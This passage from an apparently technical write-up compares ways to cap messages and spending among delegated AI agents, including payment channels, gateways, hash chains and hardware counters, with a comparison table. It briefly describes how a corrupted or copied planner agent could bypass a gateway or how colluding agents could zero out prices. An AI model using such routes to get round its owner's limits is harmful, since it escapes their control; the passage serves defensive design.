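Recent work provides parts of such a system. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) gives agents keys held in hardware, each for one service, instead of passwords and tokens that an attacker can copy. It also records which person authorised each action, but it is designed to identify agents rather than count messages. *STAR* (2026) uses trusted hardware to limit requests from anonymous clients. Its intended uses include prepaid services and AI models.

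### Payment channels

If every message costs money, a limit on spending also limits messages. Charging for each message separately would be slow and expensive, and a payment channel avoids this by settling many small payments at once:

1. The traveller deposits €4, which a bank or a blockchain holds until a fixed date.
2. With each message, the planner signs a new total for the hotel agent: 10 cents, then 20 cents, then 30.
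3. The hotel agent keeps the latest signed total and submits it before the deadline. It receives that amount, and the traveller gets the rest back.

At 10 cents a message, €4 pays for 40 messages. This resembles PayWord, except that the deposit limits how much a corrupted planner can spend, while a PayWord buyer can keep signing new commitments. The hotel agent can prove how much the planner agreed to pay, but can't inflate the amount because it can't forge the planner's signature.

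Each helper needs its own deposit, so the traveller has to divide the €4 in advance, much as MAGIQ divides its chains. An intermediary could hold one deposit and pay all three helpers, but then they would have to trust it.

A payment channel limits messages only if the recipient charges for them. A hotel agent that charges nothing can accept any number of messages, and one that raises its price to €1 leaves the planner with enough money for four. An attacker who controls both agents can set the price to zero. Payment channels therefore protect the traveller's money much better than they prevent unwanted conversation.

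They do work well with further delegation. The hotel agent can consult any number of other agents and pay them from its own funds, but the traveller still can't lose more than €4 through the channels.

### Choosing a method

The table compares these methods with MAGIQ's fixed plan, assuming that MAGIQ's helpers remember which chains they have accepted.

| Method | Who counts | Who must be trusted | Does the total hold across helpers? | Does it survive further delegation? | Can outsiders check it? |
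|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIQ's hash chains | Each helper, plus the user's signing software | The signing software and the helpers | Yes | No | The number of messages, if the seed is random |
| Gateway | The gateway | Its operator | Yes | Only for agents behind the gateway | Only through the operator's log |
| Nelson's receipts | Nobody | The software that checks them | No | Permissions and time limits do | Permissions, but not a count |
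| Schrock's shared database | The database | Its operator and every service that uses it | Yes, if all use it | Yes, if all use it | Only through its records |
| Anonymous tokens | The issuer and each helper | The company that vouches for users | Only with a shared list of spent tokens | No | Not for a particular agent |
| Hardware counter | The chip | Its manufacturer and the helpers | Yes | Only if other agents' messages need its signature | Yes, including what each message said |
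| Payment channel | Each helper that charges | The bank or blockchain | Yes, for money | Yes, for money | The amount paid |

A plain gateway is enough when one organisation runs every agent. The organisation can send all messages through one program that keeps a single counter for each task, including any work delegated further. Hash chains would add little, because the organisation would still have to protect the software that signs them, and protecting a gateway is no harder.

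Gateways can enforce budgets without cryptographic counting even when the agents have different owners. The traveller's gateway can enforce the total of 40 while the hotel's gateway enforces the hotel's own limit. This works as long as the traveller controls where the planner runs and which keys it can reach.

Cryptographic counting is worth the trouble when the traveller can't ensure that every message passes through their gateway. The planner might run on another company's servers, or an attacker might copy it to a new machine with its keys. The messages then bypass the gateway and only the helpers can refuse them, so the helpers need a limit that they can verify came from the traveller. A hash chain with a secret seed is also useful if helpers charge by the message and may need to prove how many they received. The main burden is keeping the signing software secure and the helpers' records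 complete.
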